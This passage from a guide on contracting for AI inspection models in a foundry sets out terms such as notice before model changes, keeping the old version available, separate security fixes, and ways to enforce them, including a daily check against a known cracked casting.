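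| Power to disable AI features | A way back to conventional control | No |

None of the five by itself requires the vendor to announce a new model before it takes effect. Notice of unsafe behaviour comes closest, but it applies only once the vendor has discovered the danger. For example, if a new inspection model misses every cold shut and the vendor's tests included none, the tests won't reveal the problem and the vendor won't know to report it.

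A buyer should therefore add a term on model changes. For the foundry, it could require the vendor to:

- give 60 days' written notice before changing the model, its rejection score, its standing instructions or the software that prepares its images
- keep the present version running until a named person at the foundry accepts the new one, and keep it available afterwards for an agreed period
- supply test results for each type of defect, with the number of defective items tested
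- return the model's version number with every score
- deliver new features switched off
- send security fixes separately from model changes
- give the foundry access to the version log

The notice period should give the foundry enough time for testing. Collecting enough cracked castings to show a miss rate below 1 percent takes 30 days, as calculated earlier. The other 30 days are for investigating any misses and making a decision. A week's notice would let the foundry test only 70 castings, and even if the test found no misses, the miss rate could still be about 4 percent.

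If the vendor combines security fixes with model changes, the foundry has to choose between a known security hole and an untested model. Releasing them separately avoids that choice. The vendor could give much shorter notice for an urgent fix, provided that the model and its settings stay the same.

Vendors have reasons to resist these terms. Keeping old versions running costs money, and a vendor with 500 customers cannot easily let each one choose when to update. It might instead offer two fixed dates a year for model changes, which would suit many plants better than monthly releases. A small foundry may have too little bargaining power to get even that, but several customers might get it by asking together.

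A contract also cannot stop an update from installing. If the vendor forgets its promise, the foundry may be entitled to compensation, but it will already have shipped the cracked castings. The operating company can enforce the term for equipment on its own site by blocking the vendor's connection and installing only approved versions. It cannot do this with a hosted model, so it has to rely on the morning check with a known cracked casting, and hold the day's production if the score or version number has changed.
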